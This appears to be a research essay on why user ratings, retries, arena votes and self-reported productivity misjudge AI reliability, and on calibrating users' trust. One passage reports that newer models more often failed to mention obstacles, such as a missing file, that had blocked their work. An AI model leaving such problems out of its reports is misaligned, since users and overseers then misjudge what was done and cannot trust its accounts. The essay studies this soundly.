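In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) compared users' ratings with what the users had wanted. They built a browser extension that lets ChatGPT users submit a conversation along with its purpose, a comment on how it went and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. In a two-week pilot, 26 students submitted 206 reports. The researchers analysed only 194 of these, from 25 students, because some links to transcripts had stopped working. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's comment or rating showed that it had not met the student's goal.

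The mean rating was 4.19, and students gave 79.9% of conversations a 4 or a 5, even though 23.1% of conversations failed. The mean could still be high because students rated failed conversations 3.02 on average, about the middle of the scale, and the others 4.54. One student gave a 4 to a conversation with 16 follow-ups, while noting that ChatGPT "wasn't accurate about 10% of the time". Someone who saw only the mean would be unlikely to guess that almost a quarter of the conversations had failed.

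Conversations with at least one follow-up failed 30.0% of the time, compared with 12.0% for those with a single exchange. These percentages fit 36 failures out of 120 and 9 out of 75 (a total of 195, one more than the paper reports). If the conversations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 7 to 29 percentage points. But each student contributed about eight conversations, so the uncertainty is probably larger.

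Ojewale and colleagues conclude that long conversations are a sign of difficulty rather than engagement. That seems right on average, but a follow-up is not always a retry, as with the design requests in Adobe Express. Students followed up on 69.2% of writing requests and the same share of planning requests, but 26.9% of the writing conversations failed, compared with only 11.5% of the planning ones.

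The pilot also can't show that following up makes failure more likely, because hard tasks could cause both follow-ups and failures. Suppose half the tasks are hard, and students follow up on 85% of hard tasks and 36% of easy ones. Suppose also that hard tasks fail 40% of the time and easy ones 5%, whether or not the student follows up. Conversations with follow-ups would then fail about 30% of the time and the others about 12%, almost exactly as in the pilot, even though following up had no effect. Follow-ups might even have improved the outcome of many conversations that began badly.

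The students also chose which conversations to submit. The researchers asked for ones worth reflecting on, good or bad, so the failure rate across all their conversations could be higher or lower than in the ones they submitted. Students can change the sample by switching to easier tasks, too. One wrote of getting frustrated and falling back on "simple tasks that I knew chatgpt could do well." If other users do the same, their ratings will rise even though the model hasn't improved.

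### Failures that users never signal

The students could report a failure on a form, but most chatbot users have no such form, and many don't mention failures in the conversation either. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examines 100,000 English conversations from 2023 and 2024 in the WildChat collection. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 62,557 of them as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign of a problem. In 12% the user reacted, and in the other 9% the user reacted to some problems but missed others. Someone who treated silence as success would therefore find failures in 13% of all the conversations instead of 63%.

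Potts and Sudhof count a restated request as a reaction, so a retry within the same conversation makes a failure visible. When users retry in a new conversation, they stop writing in the old one, which was the most common pattern among the failures. The old transcript then doesn't show whether the user retried elsewhere, gave up, or left with a good enough answer.

The 79% figure needs some caution because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message and so had no chance to react in a later one. Among conversations with several messages, 50% of failures drew no reaction.

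The labels also came from AI models, not the users. Three models first tagged signals in each conversation, such as the user repeating a request. Claude Opus 4.6 then used a summary of the tags to decide whether the conversation had failed. GPT-5.4 agreed with it 94% of the time when both judged from the same summary, but only 86% when both judged from the conversations themselves. Sharing a summary may explain some of the higher agreement, and neither figure measures agreement with the users.

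Potts and Sudhof had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the requests from 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The vast majority of the remaining failures were invisible, but this was almost inevitable because the original users never saw the new answers.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often run the code and see that it doesn't work. Few complaints about a subject may therefore mean either that the model handles it well or that users can't spot its mistakes.

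### Self-reported productivity

When people estimate how much time AI saves them, they should count the time they spent on failed attempts. But those attempts leave no trace in the finished work, so they are easy to forget. People also have to guess how long the task would have taken without AI, which they rarely observe.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested such estimates in a randomised trial (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and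 logged their time after each one. When allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, so their error was mainly about the effect of AI.

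Retrying may have contributed to the slowdown. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and after rejecting one they sometimes tried a different prompt and sometimes gave up. One said he had "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and doing it himself. But the trial does not show that retrying caused either the slowdown or the misjudgment, because Becker and colleagues randomised access to AI, not the number of retries. They list the AI's unreliability as one of five likely causes of the slowdown, which also include the size of the projects and how well the programmers already knew them.

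A rough calculation suggests that forgotten attempts don't fully explain the misjudgment. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 80 minutes with it according to the programmers' estimate, but 119 according to the measured effect, a gap of 39 minutes. When AI was allowed, the programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it, or about 15 of the 119 minutes. Forgetting all of that would explain less than half of the gap, though this leaves out the time they spent writing prompts.

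The trial is now a poor guide to how much AI helps, because the models are old. METR began a larger one in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Effect of AI on time per task | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
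| New programmers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates point to a speed-up, but neither rules out a slowdown. METR considers them unreliable, mainly because of selection. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The missing tasks are probably those on which AI helps most, so the real speed-up is likely to be larger than estimated. Forgetting failed attempts biases estimates in the opposite direction. Becker, Rush and colleagues say the selection problem led them to redesign the experiment (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026).

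It is hard to say how much larger the speed-up would be if the missing tasks and programmers were included. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis from March 2026, compares an overall speed-up of 6% with 20% after adjusting for them. The adjustments deliberately lean towards high speed-ups, so 20% is an illustration rather than a best guess.

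People's own estimates are far higher. For a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI in early 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, while median estimates of its effect on the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Value can rise less than speed because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise do, such as quickly building an unimportant dashboard.

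METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. They may have corrected for the bias found in the 2025 trial, but they may also have overcorrected or do different work. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Few of the people METR emailed responded, and the sample was not representative, so the medians may not hold for technical workers in general.

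Logs avoid some problems of memory but can have the same gaps as users' reports. METR (2026) also had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code, a programming agent, and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. These estimates cover only tasks on which the staff used Claude Code, probably those where they expected it to help.

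A person can also save time by making more work for someone else. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed data from 718 firms and found that AI coding tools increased coding productivity, but firms' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code, wrote more comments and asked for revisions more often. If a reviewer sends back a bad answer that the programmer had accepted, the programmer may still remember the task as a quick success.

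Giving everyone the same task prevents people from choosing tasks that suit AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The group with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight. This is good evidence of progress between the two models, but it does not show how either group would have done without AI.

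As of late 2026, AI probably speeds up experienced programmers, but by an uncertain amount. The 2025 trial still matters for what it showed about self-reports. According to METR's May survey report, it was the only known study to compare people's estimates with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure. It is unclear whether users of current models still overestimate the benefit by as much.

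### Public votes between models

Users of Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023, type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry formula. Because both models answer the same request at the same time, neither benefits from answering after the other has failed. The scores leave out comparisons on which nobody votes, but more serious selection can happen before a model appears on the leaderboard.

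Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and disclose only the results they liked. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and argued that this practice inflates scores. Selective retry inflates a user's impression of a model in a similar way.

If a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model and each gets 3,000 votes, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 6 points. On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. The highest of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors too high, or 13 points. That is equivalent to winning 52% of votes against an equal model instead of 50%, a small advantage that could still change the order of closely matched models.

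The website's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and that its simulation wrongly treated all versions as equally good. They compared this to saying that the best shooter in basketball was just lucky. They said they publish a score only for the model a developer releases, which stops developers from simply reporting their highest test score.

The operators are right that testing can find a better model. If the true scores of the 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the version with the highest measured score will be about 38 points better than the average version, and its score will be only about 4 points too high. Collecting new votes after the developer has chosen a version removes that error. The critics' concern is strongest when the versions are similar, votes are few and the published score includes the votes the developer used to choose.

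The tested model can also differ from the released model, as happened with Llama 4. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Chatbot Arena score for an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked far lower once Chatbot Arena's operators added it. The operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules. New votes on the experimental version would not have solved this problem, because people would still have been judging a different model from the one released.

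### Posted successes and complaints

Posts about AI are the most heavily filtered user reports, since people decide both when to stop retrying and whether to post. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to build a small game, it succeeds on 5% of attempts, and everyone tries up to five times. About 226 people will get a working game. If half of them post about it, and 2% of the others post about failing, there will be about 113 posts about successes and 15 about failures. About 88% of posts will report a success, although 95% of attempts failed.

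Each post in this example accurately describes a game that works, but readers don't see the failed attempts or the people who gave up without posting. The experiments on selection neglect suggest that many readers won't allow for these missing cases.

Complaints that a model "got worse" are also a biased sample, but they overrepresent failures. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of tasks and a million people each give it ten tasks a week. The typical user sees one failure that week. By chance alone, about 1,600 people will see five or more, and many of them could reasonably suspect that something has changed. A few hundred complaints a week are therefore compatible with a model that hasn't changed. A large increase in complaints is better evidence of a decline than the number of complaints, although news coverage can also cause an increase.

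Users who complain that a model has become worse are sometimes right. In August 2025, users began to report this about Claude. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic confirmed that three bugs in its systems had intermittently degraded answers between August and early September. One bug, which sent some requests to servers set up for a different kind of request, affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

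Anthropic said it initially found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Retrying could also mislead users about how widespread the problem was, because after one request went to the wrong kind of server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had repeated failures while others noticed nothing, and both groups described their experience accurately.

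### What to report

Users, researchers and developers could make their reports much more informative by giving four facts: the number of attempts, the stopping rule, the first-attempt result and the all-k success. Here is an invented example of someone testing a model on 20 database queries:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 100, with five on each of 20 tasks |
| Stopping rule | Always five attempts, even after a success |
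| First-attempt result | 12 of 20 tasks |
| All-5 success | 7 of 20 tasks |

Suppose the model also solved 17 of the 20 tasks at least once. A post saying that it "solved 17 out of 20" would be true, but readers could easily mistake that for the first-attempt result. The full report shows that the model is reliable on only about a third of the tasks. The tester should also report whether the prompt changed between attempts and how they judged the answers.

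The tester should choose the tasks before seeing any results and include the ones they abandon. Otherwise the report could have the same gap as METR's second trial. Twenty tasks are also a small sample. If they are typical of the tester's work, 12 first-attempt successes are compatible with a true rate of about 39% to 78%.

Researchers can collect most of this information through surveys, without running any tests. Alongside a satisfaction rating, they could ask users how many tries the task took and whether the first answer was usable. Leaderboard operators could report how many versions of a model the developer tested and how many votes came in after the developer chose one.

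All-k success, meaning success on every one of k attempts, takes more work to measure because ordinary use doesn't reveal it. To learn whether the model would succeed again, users have to keep running it after they already have a good answer.

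## How far users' trust departs from reliability, and what corrects it

Users rely on their opinion of a model to decide whether to give it a task, check an answer or try again. Their trust is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right on the task at hand. In most experiments on trust, participants judged answers that researchers had prepared, and few were retrying, so the results are only indirect evidence of how retrying affects trust.

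### Measuring trust against reliability

Researchers often ask people how likely each answer is to be right, then compare the estimates with the truth in two ways. To find the calibration error, they group the answers by the confidence people gave them and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (n_m / N) × |average confidence in group m − share of right answers in group m|

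Here n_m is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for someone guessing and 1 for someone who always rates right answers higher.

Suppose three users judge the same ten answers, of which six are right:

| User | Confidence ratings | Calibration error | Discrimination |
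|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 95% for the right answers, 85% for the wrong ones | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| C | 90% for six answers (four right), 50% for four (two right) | 0.14 | 0.58 |

User A knows the model's overall accuracy exactly but can't tell which answers to keep. User B overestimates the model's accuracy by 31 percentage points on average, yet could pick out every right answer by accepting only the ones they rated above 90%. Calibration matters most when users decide whether to give the model a task, and discrimination when they decide whether to keep an answer or retry.

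### How well people judge single answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used both measures with 301 people, who each judged answers to 40 questions. In the first experiment, 122 of them saw the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to its possible answers. Chatbots don't normally show these probabilities.

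| Model | Right answers | Discrimination from internal confidence | People's discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did only slightly better than guessing, much like user C. On the multiple-choice questions, which tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, they also overestimated how often the models were right. These questions were harder than usual because the researchers included many on which the models were unsure. Most participants also lacked expertise. When participants overrode a model on these questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. All three models are now old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

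Discrimination this low makes selective retry nearly useless as a filter. For a user who either accepts or rejects each answer, discrimination is the average of the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they reject. The imaginary user from earlier, who accepted 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, has a discrimination of 0.875. A user who accepts 80% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones has a discrimination of 0.59. If the model is right 30% of the time, only 36% of the answers this second user accepts will be right, compared with 67% for the first. The second user would also accept 67% of first answers, and so could believe the model is right more than twice as often as it is.

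In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models generate answers worded as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence by keeping only the ratings for which the two happened to match. In that subset, people's calibration and discrimination were better than with the ordinary explanations. This is a good reason to try such wording, but nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that chose its words this way.

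The remedy also depends on how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Newer models that state their confidence in words or numbers are still overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, with more overconfidence on harder questions. Since retries are more common on hard tasks, stated confidence would be most inflated when users who retry most need a warning.

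Models may also favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's and as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's. Users might therefore get a less inflated estimate by pasting an answer into a new conversation as their own and asking how likely it is to be right. This may not help them choose between answers, though, because the models' confidence in their own answers had little to do with whether those answers were correct.

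### Answers side by side and answers in sequence

If a model gives two conflicting answers, at least one must be wrong, so seeing several answers could show users how unreliable it is. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The participants then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany.

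People who saw conflicting passages rated the assistant's capacity 0.16 standard deviations lower. They also scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on three comprehension questions, one of which asked for the right country. This gain appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many passages were correct. It was significant for people who read two passages but not three. Lee and colleagues suggest that three passages were too much to read carefully, and that people tended to go with the majority.

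The researchers also counted how many people gave up their initial answer when the assistant's majority answer was different. Grouping their results by whether the assistant was right gives this:

| Passages | Switched when the assistant was right | Switched when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed (or only one) | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

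Conflict made people less likely to follow the assistant, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. As a result, some people avoided a mistake, while others kept one they would have corrected. The numbers are small, and they exclude people who saw one passage for each country, because those passages had no majority. They still suggest that conflicting answers can lower trust without helping people tell when the assistant is right.

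Retries may not lower trust in the same way. Lee and colleagues showed people every passage regardless of what they thought of the first one. Someone who retries has already rejected an answer, so they may see a different one as a repair rather than a sign of unreliability. If they reworded the prompt, they may credit the new wording. The two answers may also be harder to compare because the old one has scrolled out of view or been replaced.

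Selective retry also hides the most useful conflicts, because a user who accepts a plausible wrong answer never sees the second answer that would have contradicted it. On the other hand, a series of failed retries could lower a user's opinion of the model more than Lee and colleagues' results suggest, because people who read two passages side by side don't have to wait or type again.

The closest evidence on answers in sequence comes from a small study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which 16 people used ChatGPT to answer three questions each. Participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some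 became more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, and some less confident because it had changed it. The follow-up prompts always came second and no comparison group went without them, so confidence may have risen partly because people spent longer on the question.

Getting the same answer twice is some evidence that the answer is right, but the strength of that evidence depends on how independent the attempts are. Suppose a model answers a kind of yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If two independent answers agree, they are right 84% of the time. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, answers that agree are right 75% of the time, and if the model always repeats itself, they are right 70% of the time. A follow-up in the same conversation may be close to always repeating, since the model's earlier answer is part of its input.

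### Explanations and the decision to stop

Kim and colleagues then ran a larger experiment in which 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants who weren't satisfied could write a follow-up question, which is similar to deciding whether to retry, although they never saw a reply.

| What Theta provided | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer | Wrote a follow-up to a right answer | Wrote a follow-up to a wrong answer |
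|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 71% | 65% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | 28% | 28% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | 34% | 47% |
| All three | 80% | 77% | 13% | 26% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta and much less likely to ask further questions, whether or not its answer was right. A user who stops at the first convincing explanation would therefore be about as likely to stop at a wrong answer as at a right one. People who got sources, however, agreed more with right answers and less with wrong ones, and they were more likely to question the wrong ones.

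Sources improved people's judgment even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. They also cost time. With no explanation, people spent 1.39 minutes on a question when Theta gave a wrong answer with sources, compared with 0.89 minutes without them. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which users can't always count on. (People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with right ones because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

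Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is only about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83% of those with consistent explanations. Contradictions seem to make people less likely to accept wrong answers, but people still accepted most of them. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people doubt right answers.

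### What one answer suggests about other tasks

People also use a model's answer to one question to guess how it will do on others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this the human generalization function. It takes an earlier question, the model's answer to it and a new question, and returns the person's belief that the model will get the new question right.

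A model can be better at every task and still make more mistakes in use if people generalise badly. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. They soon learn to give the weaker model only arithmetic, and it gets all 100 right. They see the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, so they trust it with all 300 questions, and it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The user is worse off with the stronger model only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

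To study how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked them how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 types of task. When they paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimate. A program trained on the judgments predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

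The predictions also suggest that people judge difficulty by human standards. They expect a model that fails an easy question to fail hard ones, but a success on the easy question changes their expectations less. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a study by Dreyfuss and Raux that also found that people apply human ideas of difficulty to language models, even though those ideas don't hold for the models.

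Vafa and colleagues compared the predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. They scored each belief b as

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They then averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. A user with a given α should rely on the model only if they are at least α/(1 + α) sure that it is right. For users who need to be 50% sure, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models, 0.569. For those who need to be 99% sure, it had the lowest.

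That reversal is small. At the 99% level, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model, the much weaker Alpaca, scored 0.392. With so much weight on wrong answers, the score almost entirely reflects how much people doubted, on average, that a model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. For both models, people would have been a little over 60% sure that it would get those questions right. Because the gap is so small and the comparison used predicted beliefs and 500 sampled pairs of questions, it is weak evidence that GPT-4 was worse than the others, but it is good evidence that people overestimated all these models on the questions they got wrong.

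The participants saw only one answer to each earlier question, so the study doesn't show how people generalise after retries. Someone who got a hard problem solved on the fifth try might remember only the success and assume that the model can be trusted with easier tasks. Generalisation can also lead people to underrate a model. Seymour and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's weaknesses early later underestimated it.

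More experience does not always change people's stated beliefs. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 answers, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, their estimate did not change.

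Some of this stubbornness may be reasonable. Suppose someone starts out 80% sure that the AI will succeed and gives that belief the weight of ten observations. A rational learner would move to (8 + 1)/11, or 82%, after a success, and to 8/11, or 73%, after a failure. Many people wouldn't bother to report a change of two points. When participants changed their estimates, the changes were on average close to a rational learner's. But this comparison leaves out the cases where they should have changed their estimates and didn't, so it doesn't prove they were good learners.

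These estimates seem to affect whether people delegate to the AI. In the original analysis of the same data, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to let it decide for them, especially on the grammar task.

### Agents that retry out of sight

People who retry in a chat window see the failures. A coding agent may write a program, run tests and rewrite the program several times before it shows the user one result. The user then judges the model and its retries as a single system.

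Users can be right to judge an agent by how often it succeeds after retries. With reliable tests and up to five attempts, an agent whose model succeeds 30% of the time finishes 83% of tasks, so a user who expects 83% has calibrated trust in it. But if the user then asks it to summarise a contract, there are no tests to run. If the model is also right 30% of the time on contracts and the agent submits its first draft, a user who still expects 83% will overestimate it by 53 percentage points, even though that figure was accurate for the earlier tasks. The same could happen if they moved to a chatbot that uses the same model without the retries.

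Users also need to know what went wrong during a task. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. On most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, the new models scored about the same as the old one. The company said that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

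When a model doesn't report an obstacle it encountered, the user may trust it too much or too little. If the result looks complete, the user may think the model did something it didn't. If the result looks poor, they may decide that the model is bad at the task when it only lacked a file. They might then regenerate the response several times, when supplying the file would have fixed the problem.

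An agent's final report could state how many attempts it made, which checks the result passed and what remains unresolved. The checks matter more than the number of attempts, because after five tries a program that passes thorough tests is probably fine, while an essay that the model itself approved may not be.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Showing a second answer has the most direct evidence of any possible change to chatbots, but its benefit depends on how often the model repeats its mistakes. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and answers each one twice. If the attempts are independent, the second answer will contradict nine of the ten wrong answers, but also nine of the 90 right ones. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, it will contradict only four or five of each.

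Software could compare the two answers and show the second only when they conflict, so users in the independent case would look at 18 pairs instead of 100. Lee and colleagues recommend showing two answers from weaker models but only one if the model is right more than 90% of the time. In simulations based on their data, people rated the assistant lower when they saw several passages, however accurate it was. The drop shrank as accuracy rose when people saw two passages but stayed about the same when they saw three, so showing three answers could make people distrust an excellent model.

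Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people adjusted their trust when they saw how accurate a model was. Biswas and colleagues cite another in which displaying the model's confidence improved people's trust but did not guarantee better joint decisions. Displaying a success rate is harder for a chatbot than for a program that does one job, because a chatbot's rate varies from task to task. For the earlier mix of easy and hard tasks, a "50%" label would make the user like user A in the first table, with perfect calibration and no discrimination. Separate rates for different kinds of task would be more useful, provided the categories separate easy tasks from hard ones.

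A counter of attempts would be easy to add, and Enke's experiments suggest that a reminder of missing cases can help. But software can only count which answers users accept, not which are right. For the user who accepted 62% of wrong answers, the counter would show a 67% success rate on first answers from a model that is right 30% of the time. Counters would be more accurate for programmers who run the code before accepting it. Counters should also show first answers separately, since retries tend to be on hard tasks.

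Software could also ask users, before each retry, how likely the next answer is to be usable. A user who says 70% ten times and gets two good answers would then have a record of their overconfidence. The evidence that this would help is indirect and mixed. Seymour and colleagues mention a study in which people understood an AI system better after researchers made them think about it more deliberately. But the people in Biswas and colleagues' data stated a belief after every answer, and most of those beliefs didn't change. The question would also interrupt people's work, and those who retry without thinking may well answer it carelessly.

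Training people to regenerate the response after some failures, instead of always rewording the prompt, has better support from psychology. In the experiments that Matute and colleagues reviewed, similar instructions led people to judge their control accurately. The claim that such training would work with chatbots is an inference, and any benefit might fade once people return to ordinary work.

A user who would otherwise only swap synonyms loses almost nothing by regenerating, but regenerating usually wastes an attempt if the model lacks a file it needs. A sensible rule is to regenerate if the user has no new information to give the model, and otherwise to add that information.

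How accurate users' trust needs to be depends on how much time mistakes waste. Suppose a right answer saves 30 minutes and a wrong one wastes 10. Using the model then saves time on average if it is right more than 25% of the time, so someone who thinks a 90% reliable model is only 75% reliable will still use it. If a wrong answer wastes two hours, the model has to be right more than 80% of the time. The same person would now do the work by hand, even though the model would have saved them an average of 15 minutes per task. Warnings that lower everyone's trust would therefore do little harm on low-stakes tasks, but on high-stakes ones they could put people off a model that is good enough.
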